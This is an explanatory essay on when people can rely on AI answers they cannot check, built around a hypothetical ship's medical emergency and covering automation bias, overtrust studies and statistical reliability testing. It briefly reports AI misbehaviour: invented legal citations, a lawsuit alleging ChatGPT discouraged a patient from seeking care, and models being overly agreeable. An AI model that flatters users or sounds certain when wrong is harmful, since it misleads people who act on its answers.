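# Trusting AI answers that users cannot check: matching reliance to reliability in high-stakes operation

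## What it means to rely on an answer you cannot check

People mostly ask AI assistants (programs such as ChatGPT that reply in ordinary language) about things they do not already know, so they are usually badly placed to judge the reply. This matters little in everyday use, because mistakes have minor consequences and the user can look things up. But doctors, engineers and ships' crews sometimes have to act before anyone can confirm the answer, and a mistake may kill someone. Four things might justify acting anyway: a tested record of right answers, answers that are easier to check, an accurate statement of how likely the answer is to be right, and limits on what the assistant may decide.

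In a hypothetical case, a small ship is nine days from its destination and its satellite link is down. One of the crew has had bad abdominal pain since morning. The shipmate looking after him has taken a basic medical course. She can take a temperature, give an injection and follow a checklist, but she has never had to diagnose pain like this. She types the symptoms into an assistant that runs on the ship's own computer and asks whether he needs an antibiotic or whether they should divert to the nearest harbour with a surgeon. The reply, clear and well organised, is to start the antibiotic, watch him and stay on course.

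### Why she cannot check it

Verifying an answer means finding out whether it is right without relying on the assistant's word. This takes time and either enough knowledge to judge the answer or a second source to compare it with.

The most obvious reason a user cannot check an answer is that they lack the knowledge. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a review of markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, points out that a patient with a medical education might be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is really necessary. A ship's doctor could check the assistant's reply in the same way. The crew member can only judge whether the reply seems sensible, and it could seem sensible and still be wrong.

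A person with no medical knowledge can still check a medical answer by asking someone who has it. Even on land, a second opinion can cost too much to be worth seeking when diagnosis requires an invasive procedure, as *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) notes. With the link down, the crew member cannot get a second opinion at all.

Checking an answer also takes time. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that even skilled professionals may accept plausible but wrong output when they have too little time to examine it. A doctor with two minutes, for example, cannot check an answer properly. More time helps only if the user also has a way to check. The crew member with ten free hours but no communications link and no medical training can only wait to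 see whether her colleague gets worse.

This differs from the case of a user who could check an answer but does not. Suppose the ship carries a printed medical guide with a chapter on abdominal pain, and the crew member doesn't consult it because the reply looked complete. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented; a search for any of the six would have exposed the problem. Such failures may come from hurry, or from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without seeking other evidence. Training or a better-designed screen might prevent them, but neither would help a crew member who has no guide to consult.

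In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Trust had no detectable relationship with reported checking (a correlation of .01). The survey measured trust and checking with a single question each and did not observe behaviour, so the 67% may partly reflect what people think they ought to do. Pyae also remarks that checking is quick in a chat, since the user can look a fact up elsewhere, regenerate the reply or ask the system to explain itself. Only looking the fact up is verification. The crew member, who cannot look the fact up, has only the other two options, which produce more output from the same assistant.

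### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often an assistant's answers are right on a stated kind of question. The kind of question matters because an assistant may be excellent on drug doses and poor at working out the cause of a pain from a typed description, and a single figure for "medicine" would not show this difference.

Reliability is a property of the assistant, while trust and reliance describe the user. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how they relate, written about autopilots, navigation systems and factory controllers. Earlier authors had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even the state of being at risk. Lee and See define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose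 by it. They define reliance as a behaviour. For an assistant that gives answers, trust is therefore the user's expectation that the answer is right or will help, and reliance is acting on the answer, whatever the user feels about it.

Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they do not, so an operator may trust a machine and still leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. People may also rely on a machine they do not trust. The crew member may thoroughly distrust the assistant and still give the antibiotic because she has nothing better to go on, and an observer who saw only the injection would wrongly conclude that she trusted the assistant.

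Trust is calibrated when it is high where the assistant is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See call the mismatches overtrust and distrust, and give examples of what each can lead to. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. (Calibrated trust is a property of the user. Confidence calibration, a property of the assistant, is the match between how sure its answers sound and how often they are right.)

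Lee and See sort the possible grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The crew member probably knows nothing useful about how a language model arrives at a diagnosis, and she may not know whether anyone designed this one for medical emergencies. That leaves performance, but the good answers she has seen may all have been about a fuel pump, which is the wrong kind of question for judging a diagnosis. Lee and See also cite research on trust between people which suggests that trust based on a single ground is fragile.

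### Four ways it can turn out

If the user either accepts or rejects the answer, and the answer is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Correct reliance on the assistant | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance | Correct reliance on oneself |

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that appropriate reliance means avoiding both overreliance and underreliance, and a remedy for one can easily worsen the other. For example, a warning on every screen would reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject good answers.

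The table is a simplification, since an assistant's reply may be partly right and a user may accept only part of it. A user can also agree with a reply without relying on it. If the crew member had already decided on the antibiotic, the reply did not change the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how some experimenters therefore ask people for their own answer first, then count how often they switch to the machine's answer or measure how far they move towards it.

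Overreliance here means accepting a wrong answer, even if the decision to accept it was sensible, so the term does not imply blame. Someone who follows a source that is right 99 times in 100, and who cannot tell which answer is wrong, will overrely on average once in every hundred questions and may have no better policy available.

### When even the outcome does not tell

The crew member often will not find out afterwards which of the four boxes she landed in. Economists call a good a "credence good" when the buyer may similarly be unable to judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an existing classification of search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before paying, and experience goods, which they can judge by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck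 and Kerschbamer, illustrates the three types with clothes (search), wine (experience), and car repairs and medical treatment (credence).

In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Emons (1997) points out that a patient whose appendix was removed unnecessarily feels just as well as one who needed the operation. In Chiu and Karni's account, customers can usually tell afterwards whether a service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary, so they tend to notice too little treatment but not too much. Even a bad outcome is ambiguous, Emons adds, because a tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up can still start to hurt.

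If the colleague on the ship recovers on the antibiotic, the drug may have cured him or the pain may have passed by itself. The crew member will tend to count the recovery as a success for the assistant either way. If she diverts instead, a surgeon ashore may tell her what was wrong. So whether she gets ground-truth feedback (being told the correct answer after acting) depends partly on her choice, and she could overcount the assistant's right answers without noticing.

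Some evidence suggests that people's ability to judge advice affects what they receive. Emons cites a study from the Swiss canton of Ticino in which ordinary patients had 33% more of the seven most important operations than doctors and their families did. This is consistent with the idea that surgeons recommend fewer needless operations to people who can recognize them as needless. But lawyers' families had operations about as rarely as doctors' families, even though lawyers lack medical expertise. Surgeons may be more careful with people who might sue, or both groups may be healthier.

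The economists worry mainly about fraud, which weakens the comparison with an assistant, because the program on the ship earns nothing from an operation. Many of the remedies that Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss, such as warranties or barring doctors from selling drugs, work by removing the expert's reason to cheat. They do little about honest mistakes, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer expressly leave differences in experts' diagnostic ability out of their model. But the assistant's user is still in the same position as the buyer, since she has to act on advice whose quality she could not judge beforehand and may never learn.

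### A hundred questions

Now suppose the crew member knows exactly how reliable the assistant is, and that it is right on 80 of 100 questions of a certain kind. Suppose also that when she rejects an answer she falls back on her own judgement, which is right half the time whichever of these questions she applies it to.

| What she does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Rejected questions she gets right | Total right |
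|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects half at random | 40 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 65 |
| Rejects mostly wrong answers | 76 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 84 |

If she is equally sceptical of every answer, she loses 15 right answers. She might instead accept 80% of the answers because the assistant is right 80% of the time. If she picks them at random, she accepts 64 right answers and gets 10 of the 20 rejected questions right by herself, for a total of 74. Her trust then matches the assistant's reliability, but she still does worse than someone who accepts everything. She can use the average error rate to decide whether to prefer the assistant to herself overall, but not to decide which answers to reject.

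The user who scores 84 has discrimination, the ability to tell individual right answers from wrong ones. She rejects 16 answers, of which 12 are wrong. The assistant is right on only a quarter of those 16 questions and she is right on half, so switching to her own answers raises her score. In general, rejecting answers improves the score only if the user would be right more often than the assistant on the answers she rejects. Perfect discrimination would bring her only to 90, because she would still have to guess on the 20 questions where the assistant was wrong.

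The same skill at spotting wrong answers can therefore help or hurt. If the assistant's reliability rises to 95 in 100 and the user still accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, she rejects about five right answers for every three wrong ones. She ends up right about 94 times in 100, slightly less often than if she had accepted everything. If the assistant stays at 80 but the questions are harder for her, so that she alone is right one time in ten, she ends up right just under 78 times in 100, which is also worse than accepting everything. Spotting a bad answer is of limited use to someone who has no better answer to replace it, and a lightly trained person facing an open-ended diagnosis may well be in that position.

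A user who cannot judge each answer may still know more than the assistant's overall average, such as how often it is right on each type of question. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and "functional specificity" for trust that attaches to particular functions of a machine instead of the whole. Suppose the 100 questions consist of 80 about drugs and doses, of which the assistant gets 72 right, and 20 about the cause of a pain, of which it gets 8 right. A user who knows this, and rejects only the answers about causes, scores 82. She gains half of what the discriminating user gained without being able to judge any individual answer, using figures that somebody else could have measured before the ship sailed.

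Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equal, but on the ship some are worse than others. Suppose that carrying on when the colleague needs a surgeon is ten times as bad as diverting unnecessarily. Then she should divert whenever the chance that "antibiotic" is the wrong answer exceeds one in eleven. If the assistant is wrong one time in five when it recommends the antibiotic, and she knows nothing more, she should divert every time it does. She would also divert if it recommended the surgeon, so its answer would make no difference to what she does. Asking it would be worthwhile only if she had some reason to think this particular answer was safer than average.

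## Why people believe answers they cannot check

The crew member will probably believe the reply about the antibiotic, although she cannot check it. Readers tend to accept what they read, language models write persuasively, she doubts her own judgement, and she cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms have described similar behaviour for decades, though other experiments have found people rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. Believing the assistant may also be her best option, which makes it harder to say when belief is a mistake.

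### People accept first and doubt later

Descartes held that people can understand a claim without believing it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim includes believing it at first, and that any doubt comes afterwards. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested the two views by having people read about a criminal defendant and recommend a prison sentence. The online essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* describes the set-up, in which labels marked some statements as false and some readers also had to watch for the number 5 in strings of digits crawling past. Undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look better. Among distracted readers, the longer sentence was almost twice the shorter one. They saw the same labels but seem to have lacked the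 attention to discard the false statements. Time pressure had a similar effect in another experiment, in which people judged how much they liked a college student they had read about.

The crew member is also distracted by looking after a sick man while she reads, and nothing on her screen marks the false statements. But the experiments may not apply to every reader. Most of the evidence for Spinoza's view comes from made-up facts, for instance about an imaginary animal called a glark, and readers had nothing in memory that could contradict them. A ship's doctor who read that the pain was harmless might disagree before finishing the sentence, but the crew member knows almost nothing about appendicitis, so she is in much the same position as the readers in the experiments.

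According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people also bring from ordinary conversation the habit of drawing conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. A shipmate who was guessing would normally say so. If the assistant's reply expresses no doubt, the crew member may therefore conclude that the answer is certain.

### Confident wording and long explanations

When a person speaks easily about a subject, that is some evidence that they know it, since it takes years to learn to talk about abdominal surgery like a surgeon. A language model can write like an expert about almost anything. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models imitate experts through citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and use the same confident language for things they have made up. Readers who treat polished writing as a sign of knowledge are applying to models a rule that works fairly well for people.

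Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much the wording of an explanation affects people's confidence in a language model's answer. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 exam-style or trivia questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Of these participants, 122 saw the explanations the models normally produce. The other 179 saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and that ranged from a bare statement of about nine words to a long paragraph.

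Participants rated answers as most likely to be correct when they began with "I am sure", less likely with "I am somewhat sure", and least likely with "I am not sure". The experimenters had told the models which phrase to use, and rotated the phrases so that each question appeared about equally often with each one. The phrases therefore changed what people believed even though, in this part of the study, they carried no information about whether the answer was right.

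Longer explanations also raised belief in the answers, without helping people tell right ones from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated how often a participant gave the right answer a higher probability of being correct. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare nine-word statement, and the statistical test favoured no difference between the two.

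Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations might make its answers seem more reliable than they are. Developers train models partly on people's choices between alternative replies, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones, so training may reward convincing explanations. Also, once a model has produced an answer, it may continue with the text that best fits that answer, which will usually support it. The study did not test either idea.

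The study probably overstates how far people overrate language models in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants may have had good reason to expect a better score. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, and current systems make fewer mistakes on such questions. But neither point explains why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who saw the models' normal explanations scored about 59% or 60% on the measure of this ability, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 75% and 78%.

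### Good and doubtful medical answers

Medical questions are closer to the crew member's problem. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer such questions. Four doctors then rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 laypeople each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who had written it, and imagined that they were the patient.

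| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek further medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid and rated them about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In one case, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix his subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. That answer sounds careful and balanced, and a patient who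 did not know about the collapsed lung would have no reason to object to it.

Length does not explain the AI answers' advantage. They averaged 40 to 44 words, against 47 for the doctors', and the difference was not significant. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, rating them about 4.5 out of 5 against 4.0 for the doctors' answers, some of which contained typing errors and half-finished sentences. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to answer on such forums voluntarily and may not have given their best or most thorough answers. This weakens the comparison between doctors and AI, but not the one between the good and doubtful AI answers.

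The "low accuracy" group may also include answers that were vague or incomplete rather than wrong, because an answer fell into it if three of the four doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Nobody in the experiment was ill, and a person with real pain may read more critically or be more eager for reassurance.

### Self-doubt, and errors that give no sign

A wrong answer usually gives the reader no warning, and the reader's own confidence may not help either. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Participants were right about half the time, which is what chance would produce, yet they rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. Their confidence was about the same whether they had guessed right or wrong. Because the task was to identify the author, the experiment does not show how confident people feel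 when they judge whether an answer is true.

People who doubt their own judgement may also accept answers they only half believe. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending partly on how likely people think the model is to be right, and partly on how likely they think they are to be right themselves. Participants in the Steyvers study expected to do poorly on the exam questions, with median estimates of their own accuracy between 30% and 45% depending on the topic. When they had to choose an answer themselves after seeing the model's, they chose the same one 82% of the time. This fits the idea that self-doubt leads to acceptance but doesn't prove it, because the experimenters did not vary participants' confidence.

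People who felt knowledgeable about a topic were little better at judging the AI's answers than people who didn't. For the questions answered by GPT-3.5, Steyvers and colleagues compared people who rated their own expertise on a topic above 50% with those who rated it below. The first group scored 60% at telling right answers from wrong ones and the second scored 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

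### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists saw pilots and controllers follow machines that were wrong long before chatbots existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without it. All of them had gauges that showed the true state of the aircraft. Students using the aid often missed events that it failed to point out, and many followed its wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them.

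Professionals make both errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction despite other evidence. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

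The crew member could make either mistake. If the assistant attributes the pain to a strained muscle and she stays on course even though the man's belly has gone rigid, she commits an error of commission. She commits an error of omission if she doesn't take his temperature, though she knows how, because the assistant never asked about fever. The error of omission may be harder to guard against because there is no false statement on the screen for her to question.

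A lawsuit against ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, alleges something like an error of commission by a patient. According to Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, a pastor in Florida says that ChatGPT repeatedly described his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. People around him urged him to go to hospital, but he stayed at home until he needed intensive care for a severe blood clot in the lungs. If the plaintiff's claims are accurate, the chatbot's replies outweighed other evidence that he was seriously ill. The replies also agreed with what he had already decided to do, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that models tend to be too agreeable, which can strengthen a belief the user already holds.

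Complacency is a related problem in which people stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced air-traffic controllers a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device missed a conflict near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers detected it than when they worked without the device. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. Complacency appears mostly when people have several tasks at once, and a long run of good performance by the machine can make it worse. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice does not remove it.

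Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, looked for a similar willingness to accept things unchecked among users of a language model. Their system helps researchers search for papers, analyse them and write a literature review. The researcher must approve the search, the selected papers and the final report. After using the system for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two gave a 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 gave a 3, and 19 gave a 1 or 2.

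So about a third of them seemed ready to accept text without checking it, even though the process was designed to have them check it. Those who trusted the text more also expected to save more time (a correlation of .30), which Islam and colleagues attributed partly to a general liking for AI. But the study measured attitudes, and someone who reports high trust may still check when their own name is on the review. It also did not measure the summaries' accuracy, so we cannot tell whether a rating of 5 was too high. Unlike the crew member, these users could have checked the summaries against the papers.

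The same difference limits how far the older research applies to the crew member, since the students in the flight simulator had working gauges. If she has a thermometer or can feel the man's belly, she can fall into automation bias by ignoring the reading or what she feels. But she may have no other evidence to ignore when deciding whether these signs mean he needs a surgeon.

### When people reject the machine

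People sometimes trust a human over a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than the human's.

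In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then offered advice and measured how far people moved towards it. People moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and forecasting professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did.

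The two results are compatible because the participants who turned against the model had seen it fail, while those who favoured algorithmic advice had usually seen no results. People also reject an algorithm more readily in favour of their own opinion, or that of an expert they can reach, than in favour of an anonymous stranger's. They are more comfortable letting a machine do a calculation than make a moral or personal decision, and high stakes tend to increase their resistance to relying on one.

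Several of these conditions make the crew member more likely to accept the assistant's answers. She has no expert to turn to and little confidence in her own opinion. More importantly, she seldom sees the assistant get a medical question wrong, because she cannot recognise a wrong answer and may not find out afterwards. If people turn against algorithms because they see them make mistakes, an assistant whose mistakes stay hidden will keep their trust, however many it makes. The high stakes might still make her hesitate.

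Shekar and colleagues found signs that doctors, who were better placed to criticise the answers, were less favourable to answers they knew came from AI. Three doctors who knew which answers came from the AI rated them lower than the human answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six others who did not know the source saw no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that knowing the source affected the ratings, because there were so few doctors and the two groups contained different people. Laypeople reacted less to the source. Telling them that a doctor had written an answer raised their trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones, and the labels otherwise had little effect.

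### When accepting the answer is reasonable

The crew member could still be right to accept the reply, since the assistant may be right more often than she is. In the Steyvers study, participants answering exam questions overrode the model in 18% of their responses. The model was right on 39% of those questions and the participants on 33%, so overriding it lowered their scores by about one right answer per hundred questions overall.

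Participants had some sense of when to object, since the model was right about half the time across all the questions but only 39% of the time where they overrode it. However, they didn't have better answers of their own. Steyvers and colleagues also found that when the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose were no more accurate.

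Acceptance alone is therefore poor evidence of bias. It is a better sign of bias when a user believes an answer more because it is longer, though the extra length is unrelated to whether it is right, or when she accepts an answer despite contrary evidence she could have used. A user who defers also needs some reason to think that the assistant knows more than she does about this kind of question. The participants in the experiment would have done well to defer, but the explanations they saw gave them little basis for knowing that.

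Overestimating a model's reliability does no harm in a quiz, where someone who thinks it is 95% likely to be right will copy its answer, and so will someone who thinks it is 60% likely. On the ship, the crew member has a third option, which is to divert, and missing a case that needs surgery is so dangerous that she should divert whenever the chance of error exceeds one in eleven. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time when it recommends the antibiotic, but its tidy, assured reply leads her to think it is right 95% of the time. She is correct to prefer its diagnosis to her own, but she will stay on course when she should divert, because she thinks the chance of error is 5% when it is 20%.

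## The case for earning trust through repeated testing

Airline passengers cannot tell whether the pilot is flying correctly, and most patients cannot judge whether a drug suits their illness. They rely on them anyway because examiners tested the pilot and researchers tested the drug. The crew member trusts her thermometer for much the same reason. An AI assistant could earn trust the same way. Testers would give it questions they already know the answers to (known-answer tests), count its mistakes, and let people rely on it as far as the score justifies.

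Repeated testing would let doctors on shore check the assistant's answers, so the crew would not have to. The doctors could take test cases from hospital records that show what was wrong with each patient, and compare the assistant's answers with those records without time pressure. Long explanations and confident wording made readers in the Steyvers study more likely to believe an answer, but a tester with an answer key has little reason to be swayed by them. The crew member would then need only the test results, assuming that people can understand and use such figures.

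### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the assistant answers all 30 test questions correctly. Its error rate may not be zero, because an assistant that is wrong one time in 20 would still answer all 30 correctly about a fifth of the time. But testers can use the result to work out how high the error rate could plausibly be.

Call the error rate p. The chance of a right answer is then 1 − p, and the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances on the next. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, testers rule out any p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound, which they find by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving:

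p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 9.5% after 30 clean tests and about 1% after 300. There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single mistake raises the bound by about half:

| Number of tests | Upper bound with no mistakes | Upper bound with one mistake |
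|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The 95% means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true error rate at most one time in 20.

Researchers have begun to apply such bounds to language models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the exact version, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, to put a lower limit on how often an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks) succeeds, given its results on independent missions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, proposes making the bound a condition for accepting a system. In his made-up example, a company will use a model to answer billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the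 upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the model yet. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, and more testing might show that it is. If there were no failures, 119 tests would be enough to meet the condition.

The crew member can accept at most a one-in-eleven (9.1%) chance of error when staying on course. Thirty tests without a mistake are slightly too few to show that the assistant meets this limit, but 32 are enough. A test planned to allow one mistake would need 51 cases. In every case counted, the assistant must have recommended the antibiotic, because its reliability may differ when it recommends a surgeon.

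### Updating an estimate

The upper bound is a cautious figure, and someone who has to decide today may prefer a best estimate. Bayesian statistics provides one by starting with a prior (a belief about the assistant's reliability before any tests) and revising it after each answer.

A tester who knows nothing about the assistant might start with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each right answer multiplies the weight on each possible reliability r by r, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1 − r. After 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the weight on r is proportional to r^18 × (1 − r)^2, and the weighted average of r is 19/22, or 86%. In general, s right answers out of n give an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the tester had started with one right answer and one wrong one.

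The same weights give the chance of getting through several questions without a mistake. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability of no failures over a stated number of future tasks. An assistant that scored 18 out of 20 has an 86% chance of getting the next answer right, but only a 51% chance of getting the next five all right. This matters because a crew member will probably ask several questions about the same patient.

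The prior can be criticised as arbitrary, but it matters little after enough tests. Suppose a sceptic starts as if she had already seen five right answers and five wrong ones, and an enthusiast as if he had seen nine right and one wrong. After the assistant gets 18 out of 20 right, they put its reliability at 77% and 90%. After 180 out of 200, their estimates are 88% and 90%. With few tests, it is more honest to report the disagreement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate results for a set of priors and report the range, while Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the least favourable result that such a set allows.

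Someone who goes by the best estimate can justify relying on the assistant much sooner than someone who goes by the upper bound. With a uniform prior, ten clean tests bring the estimated chance of error down to 1/12, already below the crew member's 1/11. The upper bound takes 32 clean tests to fall below 1/11. But the sceptic would still put the chance of error at 25% after the first ten. A shipping company about to install the assistant on a hundred ships has good reason to wait for 32 clean tests, because if ten lucky answers misled it, the mistake would affect every ship.

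### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

These formulas assume that the testers decided in advance how many questions to ask. If they keep testing until the record looks good, the upper bound is no longer valid. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test that allows testers to check the results after every question.

Suppose the testers want to know whether the assistant is right 95% of the time or only 80%, and will accept a 5% risk of error in either direction. A right answer is 1.1875 times as likely (0.95/0.80) at the higher accuracy as at the lower one, and a wrong answer is a quarter as likely (0.05/0.20). The testers start at 1 and multiply by the matching number after each answer. They pass the assistant if the product reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), fail it if the product drops to 1/19, and otherwise ask another question.

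After 17 straight right answers the product is 18.6, and after 18 it is 22, which is enough to pass. Each mistake divides the product by four, and it takes about eight more right answers to make up for that.

| Mistakes so far | Right answers needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 42 |

The assistant fails if its first three answers are wrong. If it gets 18 out of 20 right, the product is about 1.4, which hardly favours either view, so it needs more testing.

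Wald's test needs about 30 questions on average to reach a verdict on an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and slightly fewer for one that is right 80% of the time. A fixed-length test with the same error risks needs 50. Wald's guaranteed error risks apply only to the two reliabilities that the testers chose to compare. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would pass more often than not, so testers should not describe an assistant as 95% reliable just because it passed.

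The method also depends on its assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which develops Bayesian stopping rules for testing language models, warns that stopping decisions may be invalid if testers use earlier results to choose later questions or if the model changes during the test. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) used Wald's test for a different purpose, to decide when a model had answered a question enough times for the leading answer to be stable. The test worked well in practice, but Wald's error guarantee did not hold in that setting. Even if it had, the result would show only that the model kept giving the same answer, which might be wrong.

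### One score for each kind of question

Suppose the assistant passes 300 tests without a mistake, with 50 tests for each of six kinds of question. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1% across all 300 tests, but 5.8% for each kind alone, including diagnosis. If the testers want to be 95% confident that all six bounds hold at once, each bound rises to about 9%, because any of the six could be wrong by chance. Lowering the individual bound for every kind to 1% takes about 300 error-free tests of each, or 1,800 altogether.

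The overall 1% also applies only to users who ask the six kinds of question in the same proportions as the testers did. Engineers use the term "operational profile" for the mix of demands that users actually make. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who took nine questions in ten from the first set and the rest from the second would get correct answers 87% of the time. With those proportions reversed, the figure would be 59%.

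Testers may need fewer questions if an assistant's performance on one kind of question helps predict its performance on another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat broad fields such as law and programming as unrelated, but let results in one programming language inform the estimate for another. This helps only if the kinds of question are alike. An assistant's record on skin infections might help predict how it will do on other infections, but would probably be much less useful for abdominal pain.

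Some weaknesses may be narrower than even the finest categories into which testers divide the questions. A thermometer that reads correctly at 36 and 40 degrees will almost certainly read correctly at 38. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software lacks this continuity and fails under specific combinations of events that are hard to foresee.

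In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) created roughly 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers, then gave them to three small language models. One problem was about counting a juggler's blue golf balls, and the model gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its mistakes on that problem when the fraction of blue balls was two-sevenths. In one instance it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers removed random slips but left mistakes like this one.

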